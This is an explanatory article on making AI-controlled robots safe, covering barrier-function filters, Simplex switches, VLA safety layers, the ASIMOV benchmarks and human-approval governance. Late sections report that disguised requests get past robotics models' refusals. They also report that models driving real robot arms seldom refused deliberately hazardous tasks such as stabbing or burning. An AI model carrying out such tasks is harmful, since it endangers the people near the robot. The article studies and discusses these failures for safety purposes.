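The calculation starts with a number h that measures the remaining margin. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an arm that must stay at least 0.3 metres from an obstacle, h = d − 0.3, where d is the distance in metres. The filter must choose commands that keep h at or above zero.

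At a minimum, h must not be falling when it reaches zero, i.e. dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h = 0. Under mild conditions, this is also enough (Nagumo's theorem, 1942). It is useless as a rule for a robot, though, because it has no effect until the arm is exactly at the limit, and a real arm can't stop instantly.

The solution is a condition that applies everywhere and tightens as the margin shrinks:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

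Here α is a positive constant, measured per second. Far from the obstacle, αh is large and the margin may shrink quickly. At the limit, αh is zero and the condition is the same as Nagumo's. In between, the margin can shrink no faster than exponentially, with h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt), so it can approach zero without crossing it.

What remains is to turn this into a rule about commands. If the arm moves towards the obstacle at the commanded speed u, the distance shrinks at that speed and dh/dt = −u. Substituting this gives −u ≥ −α(d − 0.3), which is the same as

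u ≤ α(d − 0.3)

Suppose α is 2 per second and the arm is 0.5 metres from the obstacle. The highest permitted speed is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4 metres a second. If the model requests 1.0, the filter cuts it to 0.4, but it leaves a request for 0.3 unchanged. The table shows the results for the same request at other distances.

| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted speed towards it | Result of a request for 1.0 m/s |
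|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.4 m/s | Unchanged |
| 0.8 m | 1.0 m/s | Unchanged |
| 0.5 m | 0.4 m/s | Cut to 0.4 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0.1 m/s | Cut to 0.1 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | Arm stays where it is |
| 0.25 m | −0.1 m/s | Arm backs away at 0.1 m/s |

If the model keeps commanding 1.0 metres per second from the half-metre mark, the arm slows smoothly and is still about 0.33 metres away a second later.

A real arm has several joints, so u is a list of numbers. The filter looks for the permitted list with the smallest sum of squared differences from the model's list. For many machines the barrier condition is linear in u, which makes the search a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve very quickly.

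The arm's braking ability limits the choice of α. An arm that follows the rule exactly loses speed at a rate of α × u. With α at 2, an arm moving at 1.0 metre a second has to brake at 2 metres per second squared, which is within the 2.5 that the arm in the example can manage. With α at 5, the filter would let the arm keep its speed for longer but then require it to brake at 5 metres per second squared, which it can't do, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Engineers therefore have to show that a feasible command exists everywhere in the safe region. Hobbs and colleagues consider finding a large region with this property the main difficulty of the method.

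When the command sets a motor's torque, the margin has to include speed as well as distance, because torque changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. For the braking arm, one suitable margin is h = 2a(d − 0.3) − v², which is positive exactly when the arm can still stop in time.

Specialists disagree about whether filters or switches behave better near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues associate abrupt, jerky interventions with Simplex and present the filter as the smooth alternative. Jäger and colleagues report that filters chatter, because small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint on and off, and that this wears out actuators. They add that a filter may find no permitted command when limits conflict or the motors are too weak. Both complaints seem fair. A filter is smooth if its measurements are, but real measurements are noisy, and a switch can avoid flickering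 if the fallback keeps control for long enough. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where the filter finds no permitted command. A careful design may therefore include both, using a filter for everyday corrections and switching to the backup when the filter fails.

### A system that has saved pilots

The US Air Force has used a Simplex design on F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

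The pilot is the advanced controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. When that path, with a buffer added, would touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. F-16s have only this one recovery manoeuvre, which makes it easier to verify and for pilots to trust.

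In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed the student three times to recover, and Auto GCAS started the recovery at about the third call.

The collision avoidance system's designers ranked its requirements, which Hobbs and colleagues list in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Under the first rule, the system must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling. Under the second rule, it does not act during landings, and the pilot can switch it off.

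The order reflects how pilots would react to false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection. A 1995 study tested what counts as unnecessary by having pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

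Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither organization dates its count, so the total may well be higher now. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), finds that the system significantly reduced fighter crashes into the ground after manual systems had not reduced them enough. An experimental version for small civilian aircraft caused few nuisance activations in 53 flights.

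This is good evidence that a checking layer can outperform warnings and can work without any model of how the main controller works. It is weaker evidence about robots. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages. The consequences of a false alarm also differ. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift door, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening for no reason. A robot arm near people is more like the lift door, so its designers would probably give preventing collisions a higher priority, though not so high that false alarms make its owners lose patience and bypass the layer.

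### Filters for vision-language-action models

AEGIS, a system from December 2025, adds a barrier-function filter to an existing VLA without retraining it. A robot at a cluttered table has no equivalent of the terrain map, so most of AEGIS is devoted to making one. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a vision-language model the instruction and a camera image, and ask it to name the one object most likely to get in the robot's way. A second model finds that object in the image. Two depth cameras then measure the object's surface as a cloud of points. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely noise and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.

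The method then follows the worked example, with h as the gap between the two ellipsoids and α set to 10 per second. The filter changes the VLA's command only if the gap would otherwise shrink too fast. Its calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds on average, about 1/47 of the time the VLA takes.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They put an obstacle, such as a milk carton, wine bottle or moka pot, near the target or in the robot's path. They ran 50 episodes in each of 32 scenes, 1,600 in total, and counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved at all. They compared AEGIS with two unfiltered VLAs, including π0.5, the model that AEGIS was correcting.

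| Controller | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.13% | 22.81% | 323 |
| π0.5 | 18.69% | 50.88% | 278 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.85% | 68.13% | 262 |

The gain in completed tasks is the more surprising result, because people often complain that safety limits get in the way of the work. In this experiment, collisions were ruining tasks, for example when a toppled carton fell onto the object the robot was meant to pick up, so the gain might disappear on an uncluttered table. Because neither baseline had a way to avoid obstacles, the experiment doesn't show whether a barrier function works better than a simpler method of avoidance.

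AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 22% of episodes. The mathematics was sound, and h never fell below zero in the runs that Hu and colleagues plotted. But the proof is about the ellipsoids and assumes that they enclose the real gripper and obstacle. Sometimes the first model named the wrong object or the second found the wrong part of the image. Discarding points sometimes made the ellipsoid too small. The filter also guarded only the gripper, so another part of the arm could hit something.

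A correction can also make the model fail later in the task. The filter sometimes moved the arm to a height or position that was rare in the VLA's training data, and the VLA then behaved erratically and failed to finish. In the longest tasks, AEGIS avoided collisions in 79.63% of episodes but completed the task in only 43.75%. The tests were also fairly easy in two respects, because the obstacles stood still until hit and the gripper could not rotate.

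*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) uses a trained neural network to check an action chunk before the robot carries it out. The network takes in the instruction, the camera image, the robot's joint readings and a chunk of five actions, and outputs a probability that the chunk is valid. If the probability is below 0.275, the VLA generates another chunk, up to a total of five chunks. The method does not use a barrier function and comes with no proof.

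Sun and colleagues trained the checking network on about 1.2 million chunks from simulated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The labels came from a "critic", a network that estimates how well an attempt is going. They lowered the score of chunks that came shortly before a failure, such as a collision or a dropped object, so that the checking network could learn to recognize mistakes with delayed effects. On test data, it let through 2% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones.

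They then ran 10,000 simulated episodes in each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. The average success rate of the underlying model, RynnVLA-002, rose from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing at random among several chunks did not consistently improve results, so the gain came from the network's evaluations rather than the extra attempts. On six tasks that RynnVLA-002 already did well, success rose from 86.51% to 90.72%. Each check took 183.9 milliseconds, and the checks and repeated attempts together raised the average time per decision from about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, which is slow for a robot near moving people.

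These figures measure task completion, and Sun and colleagues give no collision rate. The design also favours keeping the robot going. The first 20 steps of each episode go unchecked, and if the network rejects all five chunks, the robot carries out the one with the best predicted score. An engineer who wanted a safety mechanism would make the robot hand over to a fallback controller at that point, and the method seems to allow this.

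A network that lets through 2% of invalid chunks is also not close to a safety rating. If a VLA produced one dangerous chunk an hour and the network missed 2% of them, there would be 0.02 dangerous failures an hour, 200 times the limit for the lowest performance level in ISO 13849. The comparison is rough, since many invalid chunks would only cause the robot to fail its task. Still, a learned screen like this is better understood as a way to reduce the model's errors, with other protection behind it.

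### What the proof covers

The guarantee of a barrier function or a Simplex switch covers every command the model could issue, for as long as the system runs. No amount of testing the model could establish this. But the guarantee applies to a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. It depends on knowing how the robot moves and where things are, and on being able to write the danger as a formula. Critics dispute all three assumptions, and defenders of the method have an answer to each.

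No robot moves exactly as its equations predict. Joints wear, and an arm carrying a full kettle brakes more slowly than an empty one. Defenders answer that the proof only needs a limit on the error. Hobbs and colleagues describe robust barrier functions, which require the condition to hold for the worst disturbance within a stated range. If the arm in the worked example might move up to 0.1 metres a second faster than commanded, the filter subtracts that amount and allows 0.3 metres a second at the half-metre mark instead of 0.4. This slows the robot but keeps the proof valid. The answer is convincing for an arm with a known range of loads, but less so for a general-purpose robot, whose range of loads has to be guessed.

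The filter can allow for position errors in a similar way. If the measured distance could be wrong by 5 centimetres, the filter can treat 0.5 metres as 0.45, which also reduces the permitted speed to 0.3 metres a second. With both allowances, it falls to 0.2. Runtime assurance systems can also check their own inputs, for example by rejecting implausible readings or data from a sensor that has stopped updating. These measures don't help when the cameras miss an object or a model picks out the wrong one, as happened with AEGIS, because the calculation then leaves out the obstacle. Whether a separate layer can detect enough of its surroundings is another dispute.

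The most restrictive requirement is that a danger be written as geometry. Distance, speed, force and tilt are easy to express as formulas, but "don't pour hot water near a hand" is not. Defenders propose using a model to recognize the kettle and the hand in the scene and define a region where the kettle must not tilt, which the filter then enforces. AEGIS already does a simple version of this by using a model to identify the object in the way. The filter's enforcement remains provable, but the region is only as reliable as the model that defines it.

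Hobbs and colleagues also ask "who checks the checker?". A checking layer adds cost and more parts that can fail, and they advise against one where a simple controller would do the job or where testing can verify the main controller. In other cases, engineers can state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its output, and verify the components one at a time. In a system like AEGIS, the filter would guarantee that the ellipsoids never touch, assuming that they enclose the real objects. The perception software would have to guarantee that the ellipsoids enclose the objects, and nobody has yet proved that it does.

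## The view that the model itself must understand danger

A safety filter can stop a robot from tilting a kettle near someone's hand only if another component has located both and determined that the kettle can scald the hand. Researchers who want the model itself to understand danger point to this dependence. They argue that many hazards are semantic, meaning that they depend on what the objects are, so some part of the system has to encode facts such as that hot water burns skin.

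The standard example for this view is pouring hot water, where the same movement can fill a mug or burn a hand. Any limit on movement that blocks the harmful pour also blocks the useful one, and the water can still burn someone if the robot pours it slowly.

An engineer could remove this hazard by never giving the robot water above 45 degrees, though the tea would be worse. But there are many such hazards. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a box that is too heavy to lift and a hot cup of coffee that a robot should not hand to a child. It describes a "long tail" of situations that rarely hurt anyone but can end in a severe accident. Nobody can write a separate rule for each of them, but if a model is trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes most of them in some form.

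Some of these dangers involve no movement by the robot. In one of Jindal and colleagues' scenarios, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A robot standing in the corner breaks no limit on speed, force or distance, but a model that understood the scene could alert the grandmother. This extends the aim from not causing harm to preventing it, which is harder to defend as a general rule. A robot that intervenes physically has to move towards the child, and it may misjudge the danger or the movement.

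### Why refusing bad requests is not enough

Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues make the general case for this view in a paper published in *Science Robotics* in April 2026, which Penn Engineering describes in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Pappas says that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, has made substantial progress with chatbots but not with robots. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful in any setting, but most dangerous requests to a robot are ordinary ones, such as "pour the water", that are dangerous because of something in the room. A model trained only to recognize bad requests would miss these dangers.

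Robey and colleagues propose that developers give the model explicit written rules, put safety checks at several stages of the system, and train the model on data that shows when an action is safe and when it isn't. The safety checks overlap with the checking layers that control theorists favour, but Robey and colleagues want them to consider context as well as geometry. They accept that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but they object to relying on such limits now that robots take open-ended instructions in places nobody has surveyed.

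One reason to use several checks is that one can catch a dangerous action another misses, but this helps only to the extent that the checks make different mistakes. If three checks each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their misses are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same model's reading of the same image, they will tend to miss the same actions, and the combined miss rate may stay close to one in ten.

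### Rules in the prompt

The easiest method is to write rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. Google tried this with a "robot constitution" in 2024. According to *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, Google's Japanese announcement of the first Gemini Robotics models, Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics inspired the constitution, which helped a language model choose safer tasks for robots.

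Asimov's best-known rule, that a robot may not injure a human being, gives a model little guidance. It doesn't specify whether handing someone a hot cup of coffee counts as risking injury, which depends on whether the person is a young child or an adult. Google's researchers later developed a framework that generates constitutions, or sets of rules, automatically from data. The rules are still in ordinary language, so people can read, edit and add to them.

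Prompt rules are convenient because an owner can change them in a minute without retraining anything. They can also describe the robot's body. In one example from Jindal and colleagues, the prompt specifies that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, that objects between 10 and 20 kilograms need both arms, and that the robot must not lift anything heavier. A general model has no other way of getting this information about the machine it controls.

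Prompt rules work only if the model follows them, and for some hazards they also apply at the wrong level. The 2024 constitution governed the choice of task. An orchestrator with such rules may correctly decide that making tea is allowed, but the vision-language-action model (VLA) that then does the pouring may not have received the rules.

### Training on safety data

Developers can instead build the knowledge into the model. Jindal and colleagues generated training examples in which a model reasons in writing about a robot's physical limits before it answers. They trained models to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning. These models did better than all the leading general models on tests of whether they respected such limits. Engineers can also inspect the written reasoning after a mistake, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer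 that way.

This kind of training improves a model's judgements about a scene. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, tries to improve the movements themselves. As Hu and colleagues describe it, SafeVLA builds safety constraints into a VLA's training through reinforcement learning. Methods of this kind usually give the model a reward for completing the task and count a separate cost for unsafe events, such as one point per collision. Training then looks for the policy π, meaning the model's way of choosing movements, that solves

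maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the average reward per episode, J_C is the average cost and b is the highest average cost allowed. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that current methods mostly rely on Lagrangian optimization, which combines the two into one score:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty for danger. It rises during training while the average cost is over the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

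Suppose a robot can carry a cup by a short route past somebody's elbow, with 90% success and an average cost of 0.5, or by a long route, with 80% success and an average cost of 0.05. The limit b is 0.1. The short route scores better when λ is zero, but the long route scores better once λ passes 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22.

However, the best policy within the limit takes the short route in one episode out of nine and the long route in the rest. The average cost is then (1/9 × 0.5) + (8/9 × 0.05) = 0.1, exactly the limit, and the success rate rises to about 81%. The method permits this because it limits only the average cost over all episodes, even though the person at the table is in more danger whenever the robot takes the short route.

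Hu and colleagues object to safety training because, they argue, reinforcement learning usually makes safety a soft objective and nothing enforces the limit once the robot is working. *ShieldVLA* adds that training penalties often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious to be useful.

*ShieldVLA* improves safety without reducing task success. It borrows from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a mathematical method for finding the states from which a system can still avoid danger. These are much the same as the recoverable states in a Simplex design, except that a neural network estimates them from camera images. Where the network estimates that the robot is safe, training rewards progress on the task. Near the boundary of these states, it rewards only recovery. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, the method reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared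 with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

That is a large gain on both measures, so safety training need not make a robot less useful. But the method's cost is still 43% of SafeVLA's. The method also needs a danger rating for each image, which it gets from a vision-language model that scores images against a written rubric. If that model doesn't recognize a hazard, the VLA won't learn to avoid it.

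A more obvious drawback of learning by trial and error is that the robot must make mistakes to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this with a world model, a network that predicts video of what would happen if the robot carried out a series of actions. The system estimates from this video how unsafe the actions are and trains the VLA on that estimate, so any spills happen only in the predicted video. The training depends on accurate predictions, though, and a world model that gets the path of hot water slightly wrong could teach the VLA that a dangerous pour is safe.

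### What the ASIMOV tests measured

Google DeepMind has published a series of tests, named after Asimov, of how well models understand physical danger. It released the original dataset with the first Gemini Robotics models in 2025. Jindal and colleagues then produced ASIMOV-2.0 and used it to compare the leading models of September 2025.

Jindal and colleagues started from real accidents, using 2023 reports from a US system that collects data on some 500,000 injuries a year from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. An AI model turned the reports into short scenarios, each with an action that a robot might take. Five people answered the test questions for each scenario to establish the correct answers. Google's Veo 3 generated the videos, which last 5 to 10 seconds. The researchers based the physical limits on industrial robot standards, including ISO 10218.

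| Material | What the model had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Which injury is most likely | 92.3% correct (average of three leading models) |
| The same scenarios | Whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct (same average) |
| The same scenarios | Whether an action removes, reduces or increases the risk, or has no effect | 74% correct (top models) |
| The same scenarios | How severe the likely injury is after the action | 66% correct (top models) |
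| 164 images, each with a stated physical limit | Which objects the robot can handle within the limit | Limit violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |
| 287 videos | The last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury | Off by 0.75 seconds on average (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The three leading models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They were good at naming a danger described in words and noticeably worse at predicting how an action would affect it. The second skill matters more for a robot. In the pill scenario, identifying the risk as poisoning isn't much use if the model can't predict whether its next action would help.

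The models recognized risks less accurately in video scenarios than in written ones. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The video results are the relevant ones because robots normally get their information from cameras.

The models had the most trouble with the physical limits. In this part, a model answers by pointing to places in an image, and the answer counts as a violation if any point lands on an object that breaks the stated limit. The models made the most mistakes over the gripper's shape and type. In one case, the prompt described a simple clamp that can't hold an object whose weight is off-centre, and all three leading models chose an unsafe place to grasp. The scoring counts only violations, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score.

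In the intervention test, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Answering early is usually harmless here, but any late answer comes after the injury has become unavoidable. The task was also easier than a robot's, because the model was asked in hindsight when somebody could have stepped in, while a robot has to recognize that moment without knowing how the scene ends.

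Longer reasoning improved the results of every model. But smaller and faster models, the kind that can run on the robot itself, generally scored lower. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. A developer therefore has to choose between accuracy and speed, at least until small models become as accurate as large ones.

These results are more than a year old, and the models tested are several generations behind. The figures are better evidence of which skills are difficult than of which mistakes a robot would make today.

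### From answering questions to directing a robot

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, tests a model's decisions rather than its answers. The model acts as an orchestrator that directs a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that ASIMOV-Agentic measures. The orchestrator should refuse tasks that violate the robot's operating limits, and it should trigger an intervention, such as a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It should also keep the VLA from attempting tasks that are impossible or too unlike its training. It should ask a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous or the scene is unclear.

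Judging feasibility affects safety as well as efficiency, because a VLA has no built-in way to decline an instruction and responds by outputting movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which describes a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, acknowledges that the model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in its training. If someone asks such a robot to carry a sleeping baby upstairs, the refusal has to come from the orchestrator.

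The same month, Google DeepMind released its orchestrator Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Parada calls its safest robotics model to date. Google reports that the model outperforms its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models at following physical safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In a trial, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let the robot resume work once the area was clear. Safety-rated scanners do this in factories, but Google DeepMind had said that an earlier version's detection of people was not safety-rated.

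Google also measured how precisely ER 2 can find the moment of an important event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. The model was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 50 millilitres a second, that error means nearly 50 millilitres of hot coffee, enough to overfill many cups. ER 2 runs at four times the speed of much larger models with similar results, which makes it more practical for a robot, but a one-second error is still long for work with heat or blades.

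In November 2026 Google DeepMind followed with a new VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in safety as well as in dexterity and reliability. Disguised requests can still get past a model's refusals. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company puts resistance to such requests at 99.5% for a model called Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

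### Why a good score may not mean few injuries

A test score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, while a safety engineer needs the number of dangerous failures per hour. Converting one into the other requires information that the tests don't provide, such as how often a missed hazard leads to an injury. Suppose a household robot meets ten hazardous situations a day and its model recognizes 92.3% of them, the average for naming injuries in ASIMOV-2.0. The robot misses an average of 0.77 a day. If one miss in a thousand leads to an injury, a fleet of 10,000 such robots injures almost eight people a day. If it is one in a million, a fleet with the same score injures someone about every four months.

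The choice of questions makes the conversion even harder. Jindal and colleagues discarded written scenarios on which the human raters disagreed and videos for which their intervention times varied too much. This was reasonable because a test needs correct answers, but it removes the unclear situations in which a robot is perhaps most likely to make mistakes. Hazards are also far more common in scenarios based on hospital reports than on an ordinary day. If one scene in a thousand is dangerous and a model raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless ones, its owner gets about 50 false alarms for every real one, and pilots said they would switch off a system after far fewer.

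Collisions on real robots would be a more direct measure. Google DeepMind says it tracked collision rates for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, but mainly for stationary two-armed robots. Its safety assessment did not cover walking or driving robots.

Another problem is that the company that sells the models writes most of the tests. Google DeepMind's researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the ASIMOV-2.0 scenarios and Google's generators to make the images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro then handled video best. People supplied the correct answers, and the lead may be genuine, but a model could have an advantage on material generated by related models. The researchers have at least released the benchmark, so other laboratories can run it or build a rival from different footage.

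An outside test in September 2026 had less favorable results. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark from a group called Robocurve. The group gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a model called MolmoAct2 control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to perform five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, it gave each model each task 20 times, which means that one model refused one task every time and there were two refusals in the other 280 trials.

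The count covers only explicit refusals, so it doesn't show how often the robots would have hurt anyone, since a model may have failed at a task without refusing it. Even so, the result is a problem for the view that understanding danger keeps people safe. Much older models could name the likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios, and it is hard to believe that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have less knowledge of knives and heat. It seems more likely that their knowledge didn't affect their responses when the request was a task for a pair of robot arms. If so, better training could help, though not by adding more facts about injuries.

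A model can also apply its knowledge correctly and still move a robot badly. Gemini Robotics 2, for example, usually failed to screw in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand. Even if an orchestrator accounts for the danger of boiling water, keeps the kettle away from people's hands and chooses the right mug, the robot's hand may drop the kettle. Understanding the danger helps with a weak grip only if it leads the model to decline the job.

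### A layer among others

Few of those who want models to understand danger would rely on that understanding alone. Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that a hazard that gets through one slice is likely to be stopped by another. For Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the company advises using a reasoning model for semantic safety and lower-level controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force, with the robot's builder adding functional safety mechanisms suited to the hardware. The model's judgement doesn't weaken those mechanisms as long as it can only tighten their limits.

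This reply answers most of the objections about test scores, since a model that catches even half of the semantic hazards is better than equipment that catches none. It is less convincing about the hazards that motivated the view. A scanner and a force limit back up the model when a robot swings its arm towards someone, but they don't stop the robot from pouring hot water, so the model may be the only safeguard against that danger.

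Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, doesn't support giving the model that role. It warns against using the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any use where a malfunction could foreseeably cause "death, personal injury, or property damage". Read literally, that rules out most of what a strong robot could do in a kitchen with people in it. A developer who takes the warning seriously has to keep the boiling water away from the robot or have a person decide when the robot may pour it.

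## The view that people must approve and the machine must know when to ask

Whether a robot may pour boiling water beside someone depends partly on facts, such as how likely it is to spill, and partly on how much risk that person should bear. A model can estimate the chance of a spill, but measurements can't determine how much risk is acceptable. People who hold this view want such decisions made by someone who has the right to refuse and is accountable for the result, since nobody can dismiss or sue a model for a wrong estimate.

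Another, more practical reason is that people near a machine often know things its sensors don't record, for example that a colleague has just climbed behind the press to fetch a dropped tool. This knowledge matters even if the model is better than any of them at predicting what the machine will do.

Approval can become a formality. A worker who clicks "approve" 200 times a shift adds little protection but is a convenient person to blame after an accident. Defenders of the view mostly accept this and conclude that workers must be able to refuse in practice, which depends on the employer as well as the machine.

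### Authority from the boardroom to the factory floor

Ono makes a version of this argument in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. The paper divides responsibility into three layers. Executives decide why the company uses AI, how much risk of injury and disruption it will accept, and which decisions no algorithm may take. Engineers turn those choices into a design that sets out which decisions the system takes alone and which a person must approve. They also define the stopping rules, safe states, monitoring and change control (the procedure for reviewing and recording every modification). Workers, in the bottom layer, need the authority to override the system and enough understanding to judge when they should.

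Ono also demands escalation paths that don't penalize workers for intervening. This is probably the most important item on the list, because the output lost to an unnecessary stop is easy to see, while a prevented accident usually leaves no trace. A manager who judges interventions by their visible results will conclude that most were wasteful, and workers who expect that judgment will hesitate to intervene.

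Much of this would be familiar to a safety manager from before modern AI, but with AI the machine's behaviour can change more often. Ono points out that a new version of a model can alter the robot's paths and safety margins, so a plant that installs updates as casually as an office does may be running a machine that behaves differently from the one it assessed. The article is an opinion piece by a company founder and gives no data on whether plants organized in this way have fewer injuries.

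### Approving a program, a plan or a movement

"Human approval" can mean several things, and they differ in how much machine activity one decision covers.

| What the person approves | When | What the approval covers | What the person can't yet see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Before anyone loads it into the controller | Every cycle until the next change | Conditions on the day |
| A plan | Before the robot starts a task | One task, perhaps hundreds of decisions | The exact movements |
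| A movement | Just before the robot makes it | One action, such as a single pour | Very little, if the view is good |

Requiring a person to approve every movement is impractical as a general rule. At three seconds per approval, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would take up more than eight hours of that person's time. Approving individual movements makes sense only for the few that could do lasting harm, such as cutting, pouring hot liquid or starting to support a patient's weight.

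*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) ranks clinical AI on a five-level scale and draws a sharp line between two of the levels. Below the line, a clinician must authorize each order the software prepares before it is released. Above it, the software acts within set bounds and nobody authorizes the individual case. By this test, an engineer who approves a PLC program is delegating, since the machine then runs thousands of cycles that nobody has looked at. That is acceptable in most factories, but it means the review has to cover conditions the engineer won't be there to see.

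### From AI-written code to a running machine

Such a review needs to catch errors like the one in the gripper program described earlier, which raised the lift after a fixed wait instead of first confirming the grip.

The process starts with automatic checks, which can find two parts of a program that set the same output, or a movement with no interlock. An engineer who knows the machine should supply the rules for these checks, because an AI that writes them may repeat the program's mistake, as happened in Kim and colleagues' tests.

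The next step is to simulate both normal and faulty equipment behavior. Suppose the gripper takes between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds to close and the program waits 0.5 seconds. A simulation that uses only 0.4 seconds will miss the error that appears at 0.7 seconds, when the lift rises without the part. A useful set of runs would also include a stuck sensor and a power cut in mid-cycle.

A control engineer then reviews the program, ideally someone other than the person who requested it. Twelve changed lines shown beside the version now running are far easier to judge than 2,000 lines on their own. The engineer should also see the simulation results, including the failures, and must be free to reject the program. Approval should apply to one exact file, identified by a digital fingerprint, so nobody can alter the code between review and installation.

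A person loads the program while the machine is stopped in a known position and everyone is clear of it, then runs the first cycles slowly and without a workpiece. As with the safety controller, the AI agent should have no credentials for loading code, so it can't skip the review.

The plant also keeps the old program and its settings, but restoring them doesn't move the equipment. If the lift has stopped halfway up with a badly gripped part, the old program may start from a position it wasn't designed for, so the rollback procedure has to include returning the machine to its starting position.

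### Letting recoverability set the limit

None of this determines which actions need a person's approval. One approach is to give a machine more freedom as its record of reliability improves. Liu and Liu argue in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) that a good record is necessary but not enough. They would also limit a machine's authority according to what could happen if it fails.

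They call a failure recoverable to the extent that people or equipment can detect it, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat the injury, and that its consequences are limited. Putting a watering can on the wrong shelf is easy to recover from by these criteria. Pouring boiling water over someone's hand is much harder to recover from, even if a camera detects the mistake at once, because the water has already left the kettle.

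Their example is a robot that repositions a patient in bed. If the robot doesn't meet the recovery criteria, the hospital must restrict its use, redesign it or refuse to authorize it. For example, if the robot can't detect that the patient's arm is trapped underneath, the hospital could limit it to patients who are awake and can call out, or add pressure sensors to the mattress. If neither is good enough, the hospital must not let the robot turn patients, however many it has turned safely before.

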